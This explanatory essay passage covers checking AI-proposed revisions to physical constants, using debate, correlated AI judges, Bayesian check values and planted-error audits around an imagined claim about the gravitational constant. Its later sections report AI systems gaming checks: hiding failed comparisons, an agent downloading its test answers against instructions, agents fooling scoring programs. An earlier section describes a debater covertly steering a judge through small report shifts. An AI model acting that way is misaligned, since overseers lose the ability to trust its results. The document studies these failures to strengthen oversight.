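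Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, lone correct judges gave up their answer 19% of the time and lone wrong judges corrected theirs 26% of the time, though this reversal was not statistically significant with three judges. If five copies of one model reject a proposed revision, their verdicts should therefore count for little more than a single copy's verdict.

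A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. An AI system defending NIST's new value for the gravitational constant could truthfully say that the value agrees with CODATA's but omit that the team widened its uncertainty after opening the envelope. Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters used this tactic. Their remedy lets the opponent, who could otherwise challenge only false statements, dispute the overall impression and point out the omission.

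That works when the misleading impression concerns the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate to influence the judge on something else. In the paper's model, the debater reports many probabilities, and the opponent can challenge only clear errors. The debater can therefore shift each report slightly in one direction without losing, and over many rounds the shifts add up to a message. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for small deviations that persist across rounds, much as a metrologist looks for systematic error. This limits the tactic but does not rule out others, and so far it is only a mathematical result.

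### The documented answer was always right

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the true statements came from sources such as NASA, and the researchers made up the false ones. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, and they defined the mainstream view as the scientific consensus. In both experiments, existing sources supported the correct side. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used problems whose answers a computer can check, so the correct answers didn't depend on scientific consensus. None of these studies shows whether debate helps when the accepted answer is false.

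Experiments show that debate can move some people away from a false belief. But the debater arguing for the truth had strong published evidence to cite, an advantage it would lose in a real revision. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, the true side could cite the airliner Concorde, which entered service in 1976, and the American ban on supersonic passenger flights. The false side had to argue that you cannot ban something that does not exist. If the scientific consensus were wrong, the false side could cite the textbooks and most of the published measurements, while the true side might have one new calculation.

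The same debate shows how hard it is to write good reference answers. According to the true statement, the ban constrained an "existing market", but the debater dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde carried paying passengers. According to the false statement, the United States funded research on supersonic airliners and then gave up. That is close to what happened, since Congress ended funding for an American one in 1971. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked their statements. The faulty questions in physics tests suggest that such a check might have removed some of these statements.

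Even if debate worked equally well when the correct answer contradicts the consensus, a verdict would be weak evidence. Suppose that one proposed revision in ten is correct, and that judges reach the right verdict 70% of the time, about as often as in Rahman and colleagues' study. When they accept a revision, the probability that it is correct rises from 10% to 21%. With the 57.6% accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, it rises to 13%. Such a verdict may be enough to decide which claims an expert should read first, but not to change a recommended value.

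Researchers could test the missing case, in which the accepted answer is actually wrong, with the expert solutions that physicists corrected in TheoPhysEval. One AI system could defend the original solution and another the correction, with physicists from other fields as judges. The same judges would also need to see debates in which an AI system wrongly attacks a sound solution. The models' training data must not reveal which side is right. The test would cover only questions whose answers experts can rederive.

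### Is science itself a model for oversight?

Scientists have often discovered truths that nobody knew beforehand, which is also the goal of scalable oversight, so some AI safety researchers argue for copying the way science works. In their view, science's greatest strength is that it tests ideas against outcomes. The persuasiveness of an argument for a prediction does not affect whether the experimental result matches it. For example, the dispute over the electron's charge ended because of new measurements rather than better arguments.

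On this view, developers should reward an AI system when its predictions come true, not when it convinces a judge. If a separate system is good at forecasting results, developers could reward an idea before the experiment is done, based on how much it improves the forecast. Debate resembles peer review, where people gain by convincing their colleagues. The papers in SCORE had passed peer review, and only about half of them replicated.

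Science involves more than outcomes, though. Much progress comes from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and report their failures honestly. Training an AI system only to make correct predictions doesn't reward it for explaining them or sharing what it has learned.

The more serious reply is that some claims can't be checked against outcomes in time. Science has corrected many wrong ideas, such as the ether that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light, but this took decades of repeated trials. That process is acceptable for the gravitational constant, where an unexplained disagreement does little harm, but not for a claim that a new AI system will behave safely when it has the chance to cause a disaster. Nobody can let the system try and then correct the mistake. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead, and they can easily misjudge how far different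 studies depend on the same assumption.

Early outcomes can also be wrong. In 1928, a forecaster rewarded for predicting the next X-ray value of the electron's charge would have done best by repeating Millikan's incorrect number, because Wadlund reported the same value. Rewards have to depend on measurements that do not share the error, and these may take years to arrive.

Debate and experiment complement each other fairly well for claims about constants and laws. Debate can help find the one correction or assumption worth testing, and an experiment can then settle it. The experiment also shows whether the judges were right, so a laboratory that kept records of its debates could eventually measure how reliable the debates are. For claims that no experiment can settle in time, people would have to rely much more on debate, without a record of how often it had led judges to the right answer.

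## Checking a claimed revision step by step: a worked example

An imagined claim about the gravitational constant, G, shows how people could test a proposed revision and how confident they could be in it after each step.

### An imagined claim about leftover gas

Suppose an AI system reads the papers behind the 16 measurements of G that CODATA uses, and the laboratory records for ten of them. It reports that the recommended value, 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², is too high by 100 parts per million (ppm). The correct value would then be about 6.67363, lower by 4.5 of CODATA's standard uncertainties.

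The system claims that gas left in the vacuum chambers distorted the measurements. When experimenters move the heavy outer masses, the masses slightly warm one side of the chamber, and the gas there pushes the hanging masses in the same direction as the outer masses' gravity. According to the system, several laboratories never corrected for this. The claim and its numbers are invented for this example, but the idea is plausible, since NIST's team found a gas effect of about 45 ppm in its own balance.

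### Checks that need only existing records

As it stands, the claim would be hard to disprove. Results for G disagree by much more than their stated uncertainties, so some of the experiments the system identifies are bound to be high anyway. The overseers should ask for a formula that predicts the error in each experiment. Suppose the system answers that a result is too high by 40 ppm for every millipascal of gas pressure. An experiment at 1 millipascal should then be 40 ppm too high, and one at 4 millipascals 160 ppm too high. The pressures in the records it has seen average 2.5 millipascals, which gives the 100 ppm. The corrected results should also agree with one another better than the published ones do. If they scatter as much as before, the claim has failed.

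The system may have compared the results with many variables besides pressure, such as the temperature, the age of the suspension or the density of the masses, and reported whichever matched best. If each comparison has a 10% chance of matching by luck, 20 independent comparisons have an 88% chance of producing at least one match (1 − 0.9²⁰). Overseers with a full log can allow for this by requiring a match so close that luck would produce it only 0.5% of the time in any one comparison, which brings the overall risk back to about 10%.

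The software that runs the analyses should write this log, not the AI system. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends working from raw data because language models tend to mistake errors for real signals and to describe mediocre results too favourably.

Next, somebody who has not seen the system's code should recalculate the gas force from the shape of the apparatus and the physics of gases. This would expose a wrong unit, an algebra slip or a programming mistake, and is worth doing even when a program has already approved the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of AI agents do research in optimisation theory and physical science for several weeks. The agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit by other agents found that the checking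 program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a stricter check, although none turned out to be false. Recalculating the gas force would not reveal a faulty pressure gauge, because both calculations would use its readings.

So far, the formula has been tested only on data the system had already seen. The overseers still have the pressure readings from the other six laboratories, which exist only in laboratory notebooks. The system probably learned all 16 published values of G in training, but it cannot have learned these readings. The overseers put them into the formula to predict which three of the six results are the highest. A useless formula would get this right one time in 20. A correct prediction therefore makes it unlikely that the formula fits only the ten experiments it came from.

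Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, used withheld data in a similar way. AI agents searched records of starlight for the regular dips that a planet causes as it passes in front of its star, and a program tested their claims on later observations that the agents could not read. For one star, the dips came back when predicted, which would happen by luck about once in 500 tries. Ganesan calls it only a candidate, because two stars eclipsing each other could cause the same dips. The gas claim has a similar weakness at this stage, because laboratories with poor vacuums may also have had older instruments for measuring distances, and those could be the real cause.

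### Checks that need new measurements

An experimenter can separate these two causes by changing the pressure. If a laboratory lets in gas until the pressure rises from 1 to 9 millipascals, the formula predicts that the measured G will rise by 320 ppm, whereas an error in the distances would not make the measured G change with pressure. Before the laboratory starts, the overseers give the predicted number to somebody outside the project in a sealed envelope, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The laboratory then analyses its data blind, as NIST's team did, so that nobody can adjust the result to fit the prediction.

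Such a test might take months rather than years, because most errors in the masses and distances affect both runs equally and cancel in the difference. It could also give an intermediate result. If the measured G rose by only 80 ppm, the gas effect would be real but a quarter as strong as claimed. The recommended value would then be about 25 ppm too high, hardly more than its stated uncertainty of 22 ppm.

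Even a rise of exactly 320 ppm would not establish the new value of G. As in Millikan's oil-drop experiment, other errors may partly cancel the main one. Ruling out faults common to all balances with hanging masses requires measuring G without such a balance, for example by tracking atoms in free fall.

That measurement would have to be very precise. Suppose it gives exactly the AI system's value, with an uncertainty of 57 ppm, the same as NIST's in 2026. If errors follow a normal distribution, this result is e^((100/57)²/2), or about 4.7, times as likely if the system is right as if the old value is right. At 20 ppm the calculated factor would be more than 200,000, but large errors are too common in real measurements of constants for that figure to be reliable. NIST's actual result lies between the two values and is only about 1.5 times as likely under the imagined revision as under the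 old value. If the AI system knew that result when it made its claim, the claim should not count as a successful prediction.

### What a passed check is worth

The value of a check depends on its hit rate, the share of true claims that pass, and its false-alarm rate, the share of false claims that pass. It also depends on the prior, the probability that the claim was true before anyone checked it. If the prior is p, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, the probability that a claim is true after it passes is

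ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

For the gas claim, suppose there is a 20% chance that the recommended value is off by about 100 ppm, a 50% chance that such an error would make it too high, and a 50% chance that the system has then found the right cause. The prior is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

Out of 1,000 claims like this, 50 are true and 950 are false. A check with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% passes 40 of the true claims and 95 of the false ones. The probability that a claim that passes is true is therefore 40/135, or about 30%. A second, independent check of the same quality passes 32 of those 40 true claims and about 9.5 of the 95 false ones, which raises the probability to about 77%. But if the second check repeats the first, such as by running the same code on the same records, all 135 claims pass again and the probability stays at about 30%.

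Many real checks are partly independent. Suppose the second check repeats the first check's verdict half the time and is independent the other half. It then passes 90% of the remaining true claims and 55% of the remaining false ones, and the probability that the claim is true rises only to 41%. The table gives the results for other priors.

| Prior | After one check | Second check repeats the first | Second check half independent | Second check independent |
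|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 1% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% | 41% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

If the AI system's proposed explanation had been a failure of Newton's law instead of leftover gas, a prior of 0.1% might be too high. Even if that claim passed two independent checks of this quality, it would still very probably be false.

Adding more checks also means rejecting more true claims. Two independent checks reject 18 of the 50, and three reject about 24. A claim that fails the first check still has about a 1.2% chance of being true. Overseers should therefore record why each claim failed, so that they can return to one that failed only because a laboratory had lost its notebooks.

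### Ten checkers that count as three or four

An overseer could ask ten AI systems to recalculate the gas force and count ten confirmations. But if the systems tend to make the same mistakes, n of them are worth only about

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent checkers, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 test items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because even a million with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Using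 different model families, instructions or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors. The judges in both studies assessed text, so the correlation for calculations about G could be higher or lower.

Different kinds of checks can also share an assumption. In one of Ganesan's experiments, AI agents looked for a smaller sorting network, which is a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order. The agent that set up the task accidentally reversed the scoring, so larger networks scored higher. The scoring program passed its tests because they checked the values but not the direction. A second agent audited the task but assumed the direction was correct. A third, writing the report, noticed that two scores did not match but did not find out why. The search found no smaller network, so the mistake did no damage, but if it had found one, the system would probably have failed to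 report it.

For the gas claim, an eleventh AI recalculation would add very little. It would be more useful to find out when each laboratory last calibrated its pressure gauge.

### How often real checkers find errors

The rates of 80% and 10% are only illustrations. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had admitted. The models had to list every error in each paper. The best one, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the known errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. It therefore made roughly 315 reports to find 19 errors, and a physicist would have had to check about 16 reports for each confirmed error. Some of the unmatched reports may have identified real errors that nobody had admitted.

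All the models in that study are long out of date. GPT-6 Astra's corrections to expert solutions suggest that hit rates for calculations are now much higher, but the list of 872 supposed errors in astrophysics papers suggests that false alarms are still a problem.

A checker can also detect that something is wrong without identifying the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in models from 2024 and 2025. On difficult science questions, the best model correctly identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. Even a model that could compare each flawed solution with a correct one matched the experts' answer only 79% of the time, so some errors were hard to identify.

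Their hardest task used arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and human experts 26%. The argument for the imagined revision could easily be of this kind. If G really is lower than the recommended value, but the discrepancy comes from an error in the distances rather than from the gas, checkers may accept the gas explanation because its conclusion is right.

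Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested a program that compares values in an AI system's answers with reference databases. When it finds a mismatch, it gives the system the reference value and asks it to try again. If a share e₀ of the values is wrong at first, the share that is wrong afterwards is

e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb.

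Here d is the share of wrong values that the program detects, r the share of those that the AI system then corrects, f the false-alarm rate, and b the share of false alarms that turn a right value into a wrong one. For chemical formulas, e₀ was 22%, d was 82% and r was 97%. If we ignore false alarms, the equation gives 4.5%, close to the 4% that Polat and colleagues measured. Errors were much harder to find than to fix. The AI systems corrected at least 80% of the detected errors for every type of value, but the share of errors that the program detected ranged from 19% to 94%.

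The equation also shows that if every value is already right, checking can only do harm. This happened with 35 physical constants from CODATA's 2022 list. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 gave all of them correctly without the program, but only 97% and 94% with it. The program had an outdated reference for the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which physicists use to calculate the entropy of gases and quote for two standard pressures. The harm disappeared when Polat and colleagues corrected the reference.

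A similar mismatch affected band gaps, which help determine how well a material conducts electricity. A simple version of the check flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental results. The database contained theoretical values, which are systematically too low.

Another detector flagged a value whenever an AI system gave different answers on repeated attempts. For one property, it flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's values, including 94% of the correct ones. If a check flags right and wrong values equally often, a flag leaves a 5% prior at 5%. The database check has a more basic limitation for revisions because it treats the reference as correct, so it would mark 6.67363 as an error.

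### Planted errors in AI research

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning at every step. To test how well its work could be checked, they took 50 claims from one of its projects and altered 25 to make the results look better. An AI auditor then tried to find the altered claims, with a score of 1 meaning that it found them all and raised no false alarms. It scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67, so without the record the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims.

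A record is not enough if the evidence in it is hard to find. Another AI system's files were disorganised, and all three auditors missed that somebody had deleted a warning from the report. The warning was that the system had used the same data both to choose its model and to test it.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had an AI auditor and the full research record.

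| | Paper and code | With AI auditor and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group had both the AI auditor and the extra records, so the study cannot show how much each helped. Reports that did not match a planted error could still have been correct, because the paper may have contained other mistakes.

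People without such help also miss many errors. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. Finding 80% of errors would therefore be a considerable improvement on ordinary peer review.

The program that judged planet claims in Ganesan's study came closer to the illustrative rates. It accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates and none of 80 random fakes, which suggests a hit rate of about 78% and a false-alarm rate below 4%. But random fakes are easier to reject than false claims that an AI system has worked on for an hour.

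### LIGO's planted signal

In September 2010, software at LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, flagged a strong signal. It looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so physicists called it the Big Dog. They knew that a few colleagues were allowed to plant false signals by secretly moving the detectors' mirrors, but not whether this was one.

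LIGO and its European partner Virgo spent about six months analyzing the signal. They estimated that noise would imitate such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

Physicists call this a blind injection. Unlike a blind analysis, it hides whether there is anything real to find. Because the false signal entered at the mirrors, the exercise tested the detectors, the software, the statistics and the physicists' decisions about what to publish, whereas OPERA's artificial time shift had tested only the analysis. LIGO's exercise took hundreds of people months of work. It also meant that the physicists had to make sure nobody had planted the real signal that arrived in 2015.

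A laboratory could run a similar test for claims about G. A colleague would secretly add a small weight to one of the outer masses in some runs and change nothing in the others. The AI system and its checkers would then decide which runs contained a fault. The laboratory could calculate their hit rate from the altered runs and their false-alarm rate from the unaltered ones.

A few runs would not be enough. If the checkers wrongly reported a fault in 2 of 20 unaltered runs, the measured false-alarm rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be as high as about 32%. At 32%, a claim with a 5% prior that passed the check would have a 12% chance of being true, compared with 30% at the measured rate. Planted faults also tend to be the kind that people have thought of, so high scores on them are weak evidence that the checkers would catch a subtle effect nobody has considered.

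### Choosing which claims to check

An AI system can produce the gas claim in minutes, while NIST's measurement of G took ten years. A claim's length is also a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents for a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, and the agents produced enough material for 45 papers and eight laboratory projects. One person spending three working days on each would need more than seven months to review them all. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September 2026. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. This figure doesn't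 measure how many errors they caught.

Ranking claims well can save years of work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked an AI system called Co-Scientist how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The top one matched an unpublished conclusion that had taken his team most of a decade to reach. Penadés could recognise it because his team had already done the work. A laboratory starting from scratch would still have had to test that explanation, but it would have known to start there.

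Cheap checks should come first. The table tracks 200 imagined claims with a prior of 5%, assuming the checks are independent and each has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The costs are rough guesses.

| Check | Cost per claim | Claims checked | Total cost | True claims left | False claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and recalculation | 2 days | 200 | 400 days | 8 | 19 |
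| Withheld experiments | 10 days | 27 | 270 days | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Sealed prediction | 6 months | 8.3 | about 4 years | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| New measurement of G | 10 years | 5.3 | 53 years | – | – |

Measuring G anew for all 200 claims would take 2,000 laboratory-years. The cheap checks reduce this to 53 laboratory-years, still more than anyone is likely to pay for. The overseers therefore have to weigh the probability that a claim is true and the benefit of correcting the value against the cost of the next check. The imagined claim would not rank very high, because so little depends on the last digits of G. An equally probable claim about atomic clocks should come before it. A cheap experiment that tests several claims at once should also move up. For instance, one run at a higher pressure would test every claim that gas caused an error.

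In this example, the early checks also reject almost half of the true claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend that experts check a random sample of the claims AI reviewers accept, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. Checking a sample of the rejected claims as well would show how many correct revisions the early checks reject.

### If the proposer games the checks

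All these probabilities assume that the AI system does not try to defeat the checks. If it made 20 comparisons but reported only the one that matched, a false claim would pass 88% of the time instead of 10%, and a true one almost always. The probability that a claim is true after passing would then be about 6%, barely above the 5% prior. In practice the comparisons would overlap, so the probability would fall somewhat less, but overseers who did not know about the other 19 would still believe it was 30%.

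AI systems have already done comparable things. An earlier version of Queen and colleagues' system downloaded the answers to its own test, despite instructions not to. The researchers discovered this with an AI auditor, returned to a version saved before the download, blocked the website and repeated the later work. Without the saved record, they might have had to throw out the whole project or, worse, might have believed its results.

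In Ganesan's experiments, agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, usually within a single round. One group had to build the smallest neural network that could add two numbers, and fooled the program that counted the network's parameters. Ganesan also twice had to rewrite the program that judged planet claims to close loopholes. A false-alarm rate measured on random fakes would therefore have been much too low for claims from these agents.

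Overseers can make gaming harder by keeping the log and the withheld data where the AI system cannot reach them. They should also let it submit only one formula for the withheld experiments. If it can keep trying until something passes, it learns a little about the withheld data from each result, and those data gradually become part of its training data. If overseers catch the system hiding failed runs, they should recheck its earlier claims, because those may have passed in the same way.

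The sealed prediction is harder to game because the system makes it before the result exists. That protection disappears if the same system also runs the balance or analyses the new data, so the laboratory should do both without the system, even if that takes longer.
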